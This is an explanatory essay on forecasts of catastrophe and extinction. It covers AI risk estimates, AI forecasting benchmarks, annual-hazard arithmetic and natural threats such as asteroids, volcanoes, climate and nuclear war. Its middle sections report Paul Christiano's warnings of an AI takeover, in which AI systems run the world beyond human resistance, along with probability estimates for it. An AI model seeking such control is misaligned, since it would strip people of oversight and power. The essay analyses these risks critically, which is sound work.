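| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they too gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The four results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, could explain all four.

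The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The superforecasters were less wrong than the experts. They seem to expect slower change than specialists do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology develops slowly but less accurate when it advances quickly.

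Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. That improvement is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's number.

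Forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. Readers therefore can't settle the dispute between 0.38% and 3% by trusting the forecasters who have been most accurate so far.

The mistakes about AI give some reason to go higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%. If that estimate depended on AI improving slowly, it should rise now that AI has improved quickly. LEAP's experts gave a chance of catastrophe several times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But a superforecaster could have underestimated the test scores and still be right that capable AI won't kill everyone. More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and the results may show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative than accuracy over two or three.

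### What AI's parity with superforecasters shows

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Half of each system's score comes from questions about regularly updated data, such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast future events. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

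The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, raised more objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in the 2024 comparison had worked largely alone, though they usually discuss their forecasts in teams and update them. One of the questions was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is not much like the problems governments face.

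Good Judgment also points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A model that copies a good price will look like a good forecaster. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked this across ForecastBench and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price they were shown. The criticism therefore applies to both sides of the comparison.

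On other questions, people may still forecast slightly better than AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the best AI systems would score about 31 on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared with 36 for the platform's top professionals.

Despite these objections, AI models have become very good at forecasting the next few weeks or months. This shows that they can find relevant information, work out how often similar things have happened and avoid overconfidence, but not that they can forecast catastrophes decades ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Being right about those questions takes a different kind of knowledge. If short-run skill was little help in deciding which people in the XPT to trust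 on extinction, there is no obvious reason it would be more help with AI models.

The Forecasting Research Institute credited parity to systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, none of which was among the four models AIRO started with, so its finding doesn't show that AIRO has reached parity. AIRO's 6% is worth reading as a well-informed, machine-generated summary of the published arguments, but AIRO's record on share prices and football doesn't make that figure more reliable than the LEAP experts' 2%.

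### Are the numbers meaningless?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability needs one of three kinds of support, and that the probability of extinction by AI has none.

One source for a percentage is a reference class, a group of similar past cases. An insurer who knows that 3 in every 1,000 houses in a town burn down each year can estimate a 0.3% chance that a particular house will burn down in the next year. For AI, people can't agree on which cases to count, and new technologies, extinct species and failed prophecies of doom would all give different percentages. Another source is a tested theory, such as the laws of motion that astronomers use to calculate the path of an asteroid.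 Nobody has a comparable theory of how machines far more capable than people would behave.

The only remaining basis for accepting the percentage is trust in the forecaster, and the objection is strongest here. Suppose one forecaster gives every rare disaster a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and 38 such disasters, as many as the XPT's resolved questions, all fail to happen. The probability of this is 0.99<sup>38</sup>, or 68%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.999<sup>38</sup>, or 96%, if the second is. Both would have expected the result, so it does little to show which is right, even though the first forecaster's estimates are ten times higher. Finding out would take hundreds of questions about rare events, and even then skill at forecasting other disasters might not carry over to AI.

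People who defend the numbers reply that decisions need some estimate. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI disaster is acting as if the risk were negligible, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Writing one down at least lets other people dispute it.

A range can be useful even when no single number is reliable. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction this century by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save about 3 million lives on average if the risk is 0.38%, and 24 million if it is 3%. A rule with few drawbacks would be worth having in both cases. But if it also delayed medicines that would have saved 10 million lives, it would be worth having only at 3%. The disagreement among forecasters matters most for policies with serious drawbacks, which are also the ones people argue about most.

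Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, including a very small one. Their objection is convincing against anyone who treats 3% as a measurement, or who sees a real difference between AIRO's 6% and the AI Impacts median of 5%. It goes too far if it means that people should ignore the estimates. Thousands of AI researchers could have answered "zero" or "one in a million", and most didn't, which is some evidence that the danger deserves attention.

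The defenders' argument also has a weakness. The ends of a range of published estimates depend on who was asked and how, so the range is not like a poll's margin of error. Including the Harvard audience would raise the top to about 50%, and including the graduates who saw the reference odds would lower the bottom to 1 in 30 million, though neither change would reflect new information about AI.

Comparisons within one group are more reliable than the numbers themselves. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement comes from how pessimistic people are in general or how they use small percentages. These tendencies partly cancel out when the same people compare AI with another threat in the same format, or answer the same question again a year later.

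## Turning a deadline into a chance per year

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a 3% chance by 2100 are hard to compare because one period is much longer. Converting both to a chance per year helps, but a reader first needs to know what is supposed to happen by each deadline.

### Three dates in one deadline

For AI to cause a catastrophe, a company has to build a system capable of causing one, someone has to use it, and the catastrophe has to follow. Each of these steps has its own date and needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is not the same as predicting that those capabilities will be deployed, defeat the safeguards and kill everyone by then.

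The gaps between the dates could be short. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a dangerous system could be in use before the public has heard of it. The gaps could also last years if an AI needed new data centres or factories to do serious harm, though Davila Montenegro adds that existing ones might be enough.

Paul Christiano's warnings of November 2026 show how easily the dates for different events can be confused. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. This gives a date for a takeover, not for extinction, and no numerical probability. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run the world as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. Christiano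 thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but gave no percentage.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the three-year warning without a probability. Christiano did give one, saying that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because he hoped governments would slow development down.

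A week later he gave more figures in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), whose title continues "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title refers to when AIs could have that ability, which doesn't settle whether or when they would use it. Christiano saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence, if it arrived within the year, would lead to a takeover in that same year (0.10 ÷ 0.33).

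Several outlets changed his dates:

- Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, put an undated remark in the headline. Christiano had said it about most people in the room, over the rest of their lives. A cause of death can be the most likely one while having a chance well below half.
- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, gave that remark a deadline of months and moved the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so". Wilkins also quotes a separate estimate of "maybe 20 percent" within a year, but its event is much broader. It includes any "collateral damage" that stops people living normally.
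- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, came closest. But Christiano was choosing between 10% and 1%, which is a rougher judgment than "about 10%", and a reader could take "next year" to mean 2027 rather than the following twelve months.

### The conversion

The annual hazard, *h*, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The cumulative probability, *P*, is whatever remains:

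*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

To go from a headline's percentage to a yearly one, turn the formula round:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>

Evan Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within ten years. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so his estimate implies an annual hazard of more than 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. A hazard of 10% a year for ten years gives a cumulative probability of 65%, not 100%.

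The AI specialists in the XPT gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That is about 0.04% a year if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022. Hubinger's yearly figure is about 27 times as high.

A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year. Wilkins' version gives a 50% chance in roughly one year, and at 50% a year, the chance over three years would be 87.5%.

The formula can also show whether two statements by the same person are consistent. Christiano's 10% for the next year, repeated for three years, gives 27%, well short of a coin flip. He hasn't necessarily contradicted himself, because the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development, and he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay beyond the first year.

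A deadline that moves needs particular care. If Hubinger's hazard is exactly 1.05% a year and nothing happens for five years, the chance of extinction by his original date, September 2036, falls to about 5%. If he repeated "10% within the next decade" in 2031, the headline and the yearly risk would be the same, but the deadline would be 2041.

### What AIRO's and LEAP's forecasts imply

AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, gives probabilities for several dates, so a reader can see how the yearly chance changes. On 10 September 2026, its forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

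The first period lasts about 4.3 years, which gives 0.11% a year. The 6% for the second period includes the risk from the first, so we need to remove that risk. The chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe is 99.53%, and the chance of reaching the end of 2050 without one is 94%. Dividing 0.94 by 0.9953 gives 0.944, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 2031 to 2050 if none has happened before then. Using the formula, that is 0.29% a year. The same method gives 0.14% a year from 2051 to 2100.

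The table adds the median forecasts of LEAP's human experts from May and June 2026, first without any assumption about AI progress and then for slow and rapid progress. The yearly figures are calculated from the cumulative ones.

| Forecast | By 2030 | Yearly, to 2030 | By 2050 | Yearly, 2031–50 | By 2100 | Yearly, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO | 0.47% | 0.11% | 6% | 0.29% | 12.3% | 0.14% |
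| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 0.07% | 2% | 0.09% | 5% | 0.06% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.05% | 2% | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 0.22% | 5% | 0.21% | 10% | 0.11% |

The yearly figures are averages and can hide large changes within a period. AIRO's forecast for the first twelve months was 0.01%. For the total risk to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the remaining years have to average about 0.14% a year, fourteen times as much. Using the 0.11% average for those first twelve months would overstate AIRO's forecast about elevenfold.

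AIRO's hazard also falls after 2050. This may be because the models treat the period when people first build very capable AI as the most dangerous. But the average hazard can fall even if nothing becomes safer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it is dangerous, with a constant hazard of 2% a year. The average hazard in the first year is 1%. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be evidence that AI is harmless, and the average hazard would then be only about 0.53%.

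These are also medians from separate questions. The expert who gave the median answer for 2030 may not have given it for 2050, so the rise from 0.3% to 2% may not match any one person's view. A difference between 0.07% and 0.09% a year means very little.

None of these forecasts is about extinction or takeover, and the same forecasters would presumably give extinction a lower probability. Christiano's 10% for the next year is a thousand times AIRO's 0.01%, partly because the two figures are for different events.

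### Why the speed of progress matters so much

The risk that LEAP experts forecast by 2030 is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. By 2050 and 2100, it is five times as high. Speed matters most for near dates because a catastrophe can't come from a system nobody has built yet. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, so even someone who thinks superintelligence would be deadly has little reason to expect mass death by then. By 2100, slow progress could also have led to superintelligence.

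The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt, but disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggests that much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how soon harm would come. In the study, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks looking for the reasons. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the figures were 40% and 30%. The broader set of harms accounts for some of that convergence,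 but many sceptics also seem to have thought that such harm was plausible, though a long way off.

The LEAP forecasts can be used to calculate how news about AI progress should change an estimate. Suppose progress could only be slow or rapid. A 24% chance of rapid progress would then give 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08%, or about 0.3% by 2030, the same as the experts' overall forecast. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely would get about 0.63%, roughly twice as much. This is only a rough guide because it leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario.

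The panel's own figure for rapid progress looks similar but is a forecast of panelists' opinions. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but someone certain of slow progress could still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected.

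The estimates from AIRO's models also rise if AI improves faster than forecast. Under the assumption that the best AI of March 2027 would score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The expected speed of AI development only partly explains why risk estimates differ. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, far below the roughly 50% chance Christiano gave a takeover under the fastest development. People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

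### How expectations changed in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

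That survey and that result both appear in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had some interest in this conclusion, but he also lists his own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Capabilities can also arrive well before their consequences, as most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

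LEAP's experts raised their expectations too, but modestly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

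The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its members revised their dates several times in 2026:

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought forward the date when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.
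- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made only slight changes.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

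The November change came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

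Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling without mentioning extinction in its headline. The doubling still matters for extinction forecasts because it makes the rapid scenario more likely. But under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, an acceleration as large as the one its members inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening. That surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to be less confident in the model's new dates.

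LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe were made before METR's report and the autumn's results in mathematics. If the panel answered again now, its overall figure for 2030 would probably move towards the 1% it gave if progress is rapid.

### When a deadline passes quietly

Suppose one forecaster says that AI will certainly kill everyone by the end of 2030, and another says there is a 10% chance. If people are still here on 1 January 2031, the first forecaster was wrong, while the second had given that outcome a 90% chance.

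If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, that counts slightly against the 10% forecast. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 1% are equally likely to be right. There was a 90% chance of no catastrophe if the first forecaster is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so the reader's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to 47.6%. It would take about 24 deadlines without a catastrophe to make the lower forecast ten times as credible as the higher one, which is 240 years if each deadline is ten years long.

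Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to test. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades public predictions, counts as a miss Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). But a missed date may only mean a delay. Todd found that developments AI company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

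These earlier steps are the best available test of the near-term warnings. If companies keep working at full speed and 2027 ends without AI that can take over their research, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have done badly, and any estimate of extinction by 2030 that depends on it should fall. If governments or companies slow development, the test no longer applies. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumed the fastest possible development, so three uneventful years after a slowdown would not prove him wrong.

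## Estimating the other threats to human survival

A yearly chance of disaster from AI is hard to interpret without similar figures for other threats, but those figures are based on different kinds of evidence. Scientists can count past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. They use physical models for climate change and for the famine that could follow a nuclear war. To estimate how likely someone is to start such a war or release an engineered virus, they rely mostly on judgement, as forecasters do for AI.

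After Congress asked for an assessment, researchers at the American research organisation RAND reviewed six threats for the US government in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, the threats with the longest records, to stay the same or fall over the next decade. They thought the risk from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI was rising, though they had little confidence in any trend for AI.

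### What humanity's survival shows

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. That record is evidence about all natural dangers combined, including any that scientists haven't discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be.

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years would be 0.9999<sup>200,000</sup>, or about 1 in 490 million. So either humanity has been extremely lucky or the annual risk is lower than 1 in 10,000.

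To find a limit, we can calculate the yearly risk that would have given humanity only a 10% chance of surviving this long. If the risk is a small number *μ* every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is very close to *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>, the continuous version of the annual hazard formula. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives *μ* = 2.303 ÷ *t*. For *t* = 200,000 years, *μ* is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000. For a stricter test, we can find the risk that would have made survival a one-in-a-million event. This replaces 2.303 with 13.8 and gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000.

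The result depends on when the record starts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four dates:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
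| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row gives the lowest risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, but it is based on the survival of a whole group of species, several of which died out. The paper's highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. That is above the figure in the last row but below the limits in the first.

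All these figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. Over a century, a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.11%, or 1 in 870, and a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year comes to about 0.011%. A headline that gave humanity "a 1 in 870 chance of natural extinction this century" would present an upper limit as a forecast.

The limits also apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Two hundred thousand years without a nuclear war are no evidence that nuclear war is unlikely, because nobody had nuclear weapons until 1945. The same is true of AI, which is also new. Modern life can also make old dangers worse. A government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel can spread worldwide a disease that would once have died out in one valley. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning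 from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the survival record doesn't account for the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

The record still limits such arguments. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year has to explain how modern conditions made such disease at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural threats together used to be, or at least 870 times using the 1 in 870,000 limit.

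### Can survivors trust their own record?

A well-known objection to this method is that any species able to study its past will find that it has survived, however dangerous its world is.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the problem with a giant eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that people have only a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption, and only five of the other 50 would still have people. Geologists on the 55 inhabited planets would find an eruption on five of them, or 9%, so they would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would ever find one, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record can't be trusted at all in that case.

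Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had raised the same problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* for cosmic disasters that would destroy the planet. They proposed avoiding it by using the times at which habitable planets form to set an upper limit on how often such disasters occur.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection. They argued that in a very dangerous world, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would be those that developed it unusually fast. Suppose species typically went extinct after 1,000 years, while science typically took a million years to develop. The rare survivors would have developed science in about 1,000 years, so their past would be much shorter than our 200,000 years. If science develops through a single lucky step, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits.

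The correction becomes large only if science always takes almost exactly as long to develop as it did for humans. The archaeological evidence counts against this. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the time these developments took was not fixed.

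*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that no correction is needed. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. If Jill learned that humans had lasted 200,000 years, she would reasonably conclude that their risk of extinction was low. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion. He could not have discovered that humans were extinct, but what he should believe depends only on the evidence he has.

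In the example of the 100 planets, the geologists would be wrong to consider only how many eruptions they found. Their own survival is also evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that, over a long record, this evidence cancels the bias. He acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world. His side of the debate seems stronger, but the choice matters little here, since even the correction made by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leaves the natural risk very small in all but their most extreme models. The fossil record of other mammals, whose extinction would not have stopped people from studying them, also suggests that the natural risk is very small.

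### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Individual natural threats have records of their own. Willis and colleagues give rough intervals for asteroid and comet impacts:

- about 30 metres across, able to devastate a city: every 100 years
- about 300 metres, able to devastate a country: every 100,000 years
- about 3 kilometres, able to cause global devastation: every 10 million years

Even impact frequencies based on counts can be wrong by several times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an impact of at least 1 kilometre every 500,000 years and one of at least 5 kilometres every 6 million years. The second figure, from a 1994 paper, is inconsistent with RAND's figure for 3-kilometre asteroids, since 5-kilometre ones should be rarer.

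Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact in the coming century more accurately than by using the long-term average. An average of one impact every 500,000 years would mean a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. But astronomers have now worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by one of that size in the next hundred years. This estimate is 24 times lower because astronomers now know where most of these asteroids are heading.

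The number of people an impact would kill is less certain. Some researchers think a 1-kilometre asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe, while Baum suggests that anything over 100 metres deserves consideration because of how societies might react. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide. An impact of that size could cause human extinction, though some scientists think a few populations would survive.

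Estimates for supervolcanoes vary much more. Willis and colleagues give a yearly chance of 0.0067% for a supereruption, or about one every 15,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. A 2018 study estimates one every 17,000 years, and a 2004 study estimates one every 1.1 million years. The estimates depend on how researchers fill gaps in the geological record.

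If RAND's figure is right, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.7% per century, and modern humans have lived through about 13 supereruptions. Most such eruptions therefore can't come close to killing everyone. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which was once thought to have nearly wiped out humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction. Flood basalts, lava flows that can last hundreds of thousands of years, are more dangerous and have coincided with several mass extinctions, but they begin only about once every 20 to 30 million years.

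### Climate change

The past is a poorer guide to climate change because people are warming the planet unusually fast. Scientists instead use models of the atmosphere and oceans, which they can test against the warming that has already happened.

The models predict temperatures better than they predict deaths. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considers it likely that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. Willis and colleagues think a rise of 2°C is likely, which they consider catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. They give a rise of more than 4°C less than a 1% chance, but say such a rise could be catastrophic.

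Improve the News' *Climate Study* quotes a less confident forecast, from the prediction platform Metaculus, of a 23% chance of 3.6°C of warming by 2100. The two thresholds differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap between the forecasts. Future warming depends on how much people emit as well as on physics, and climate models can't predict the elections or solar panel prices that affect emissions.

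*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that the worst outcomes of climate change were "dangerously unexplored". It focused mainly on how one crisis could cause another. A drought might worsen an ethnic conflict, the conflict might drive people from their homes, and disease might spread in crowded camps, leaving governments less able to deal with the next drought. Studies that estimate the damage from heat, crop failure and floods separately could miss these links. The paper noted that few studies quantify the effects of more than 3°C of warming, and it called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

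Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that climate researchers already give a lot of attention to extreme scenarios, many of which assume implausibly high emissions. Both sides have a point, because a study of crop yields under very high emissions examines an extreme scenario but may leave out the wars and epidemics that concerned Kemp and colleagues.

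Improve the News put "Risk of Human Extinction" in its headline about the paper. The paper said that scientists had neglected this risk, which doesn't mean that the risk is large. It called for research because nobody had a good estimate.

Extreme warming can't be ruled out. In one model, a common type of low cloud could break up and add another 8°C if carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level. This result is very uncertain. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated an older suggestion of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. The IPCC has since published a narrower range, which makes the 1% estimate hard to defend.

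ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins found no direct route from climate change to extinction that researchers consider likely. They cite the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who both concluded that the direct risk is very low. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, based on his own judgement rather than a climate model.

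Climate change is also hard to compare with AI because most forecasts count deaths as a global catastrophe only if they occur within five years. If heat, hunger and disease killed 800 million people over 80 years, those deaths would not qualify. Climate change could therefore kill an enormous number of people even if the forecast probability of a "climate catastrophe" is low.

### Nuclear war

We need to estimate both how likely nuclear war is and what its effects would be. The likelihood is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Willis and colleagues found published estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%.

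No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is compatible with nearly all of the published range. We can apply the same test to these 81 years as to humanity's 200,000. A yearly risk of 2.8% would have given the world a 10% chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long, since 0.972<sup>81</sup> is about 0.1. If that risk continued, the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 would be about 88%.

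Near misses offer some further evidence, but people disagree about how near they were. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy knew more about the crisis than almost anyone, but his estimate was still one person's impression.

Scientists have done more work on the consequences of nuclear war. The main danger to people far from the fighting is nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

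ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the best-known estimates of the resulting famine, by Lili Xia and colleagues. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. These death tolls are roughly a quarter and three-fifths of the world's population, so both would far exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires differently and found that much less soot would spread through the upper atmosphere, so they expect less severe cooling. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that most researchers agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cause serious cooling, but disagree about whether that much would get there.

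Ross also points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly supported the theory of nuclear winter, while its critics have often worked at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. If nuclear war would starve the country that started it, a first strike makes little sense, which could weaken the case for new weapons. Ross sympathises with the university scientists, some of whom also campaign for disarmament. As with AI companies and extinction warnings, these interests are a good reason to check the arguments but don't show who is right.

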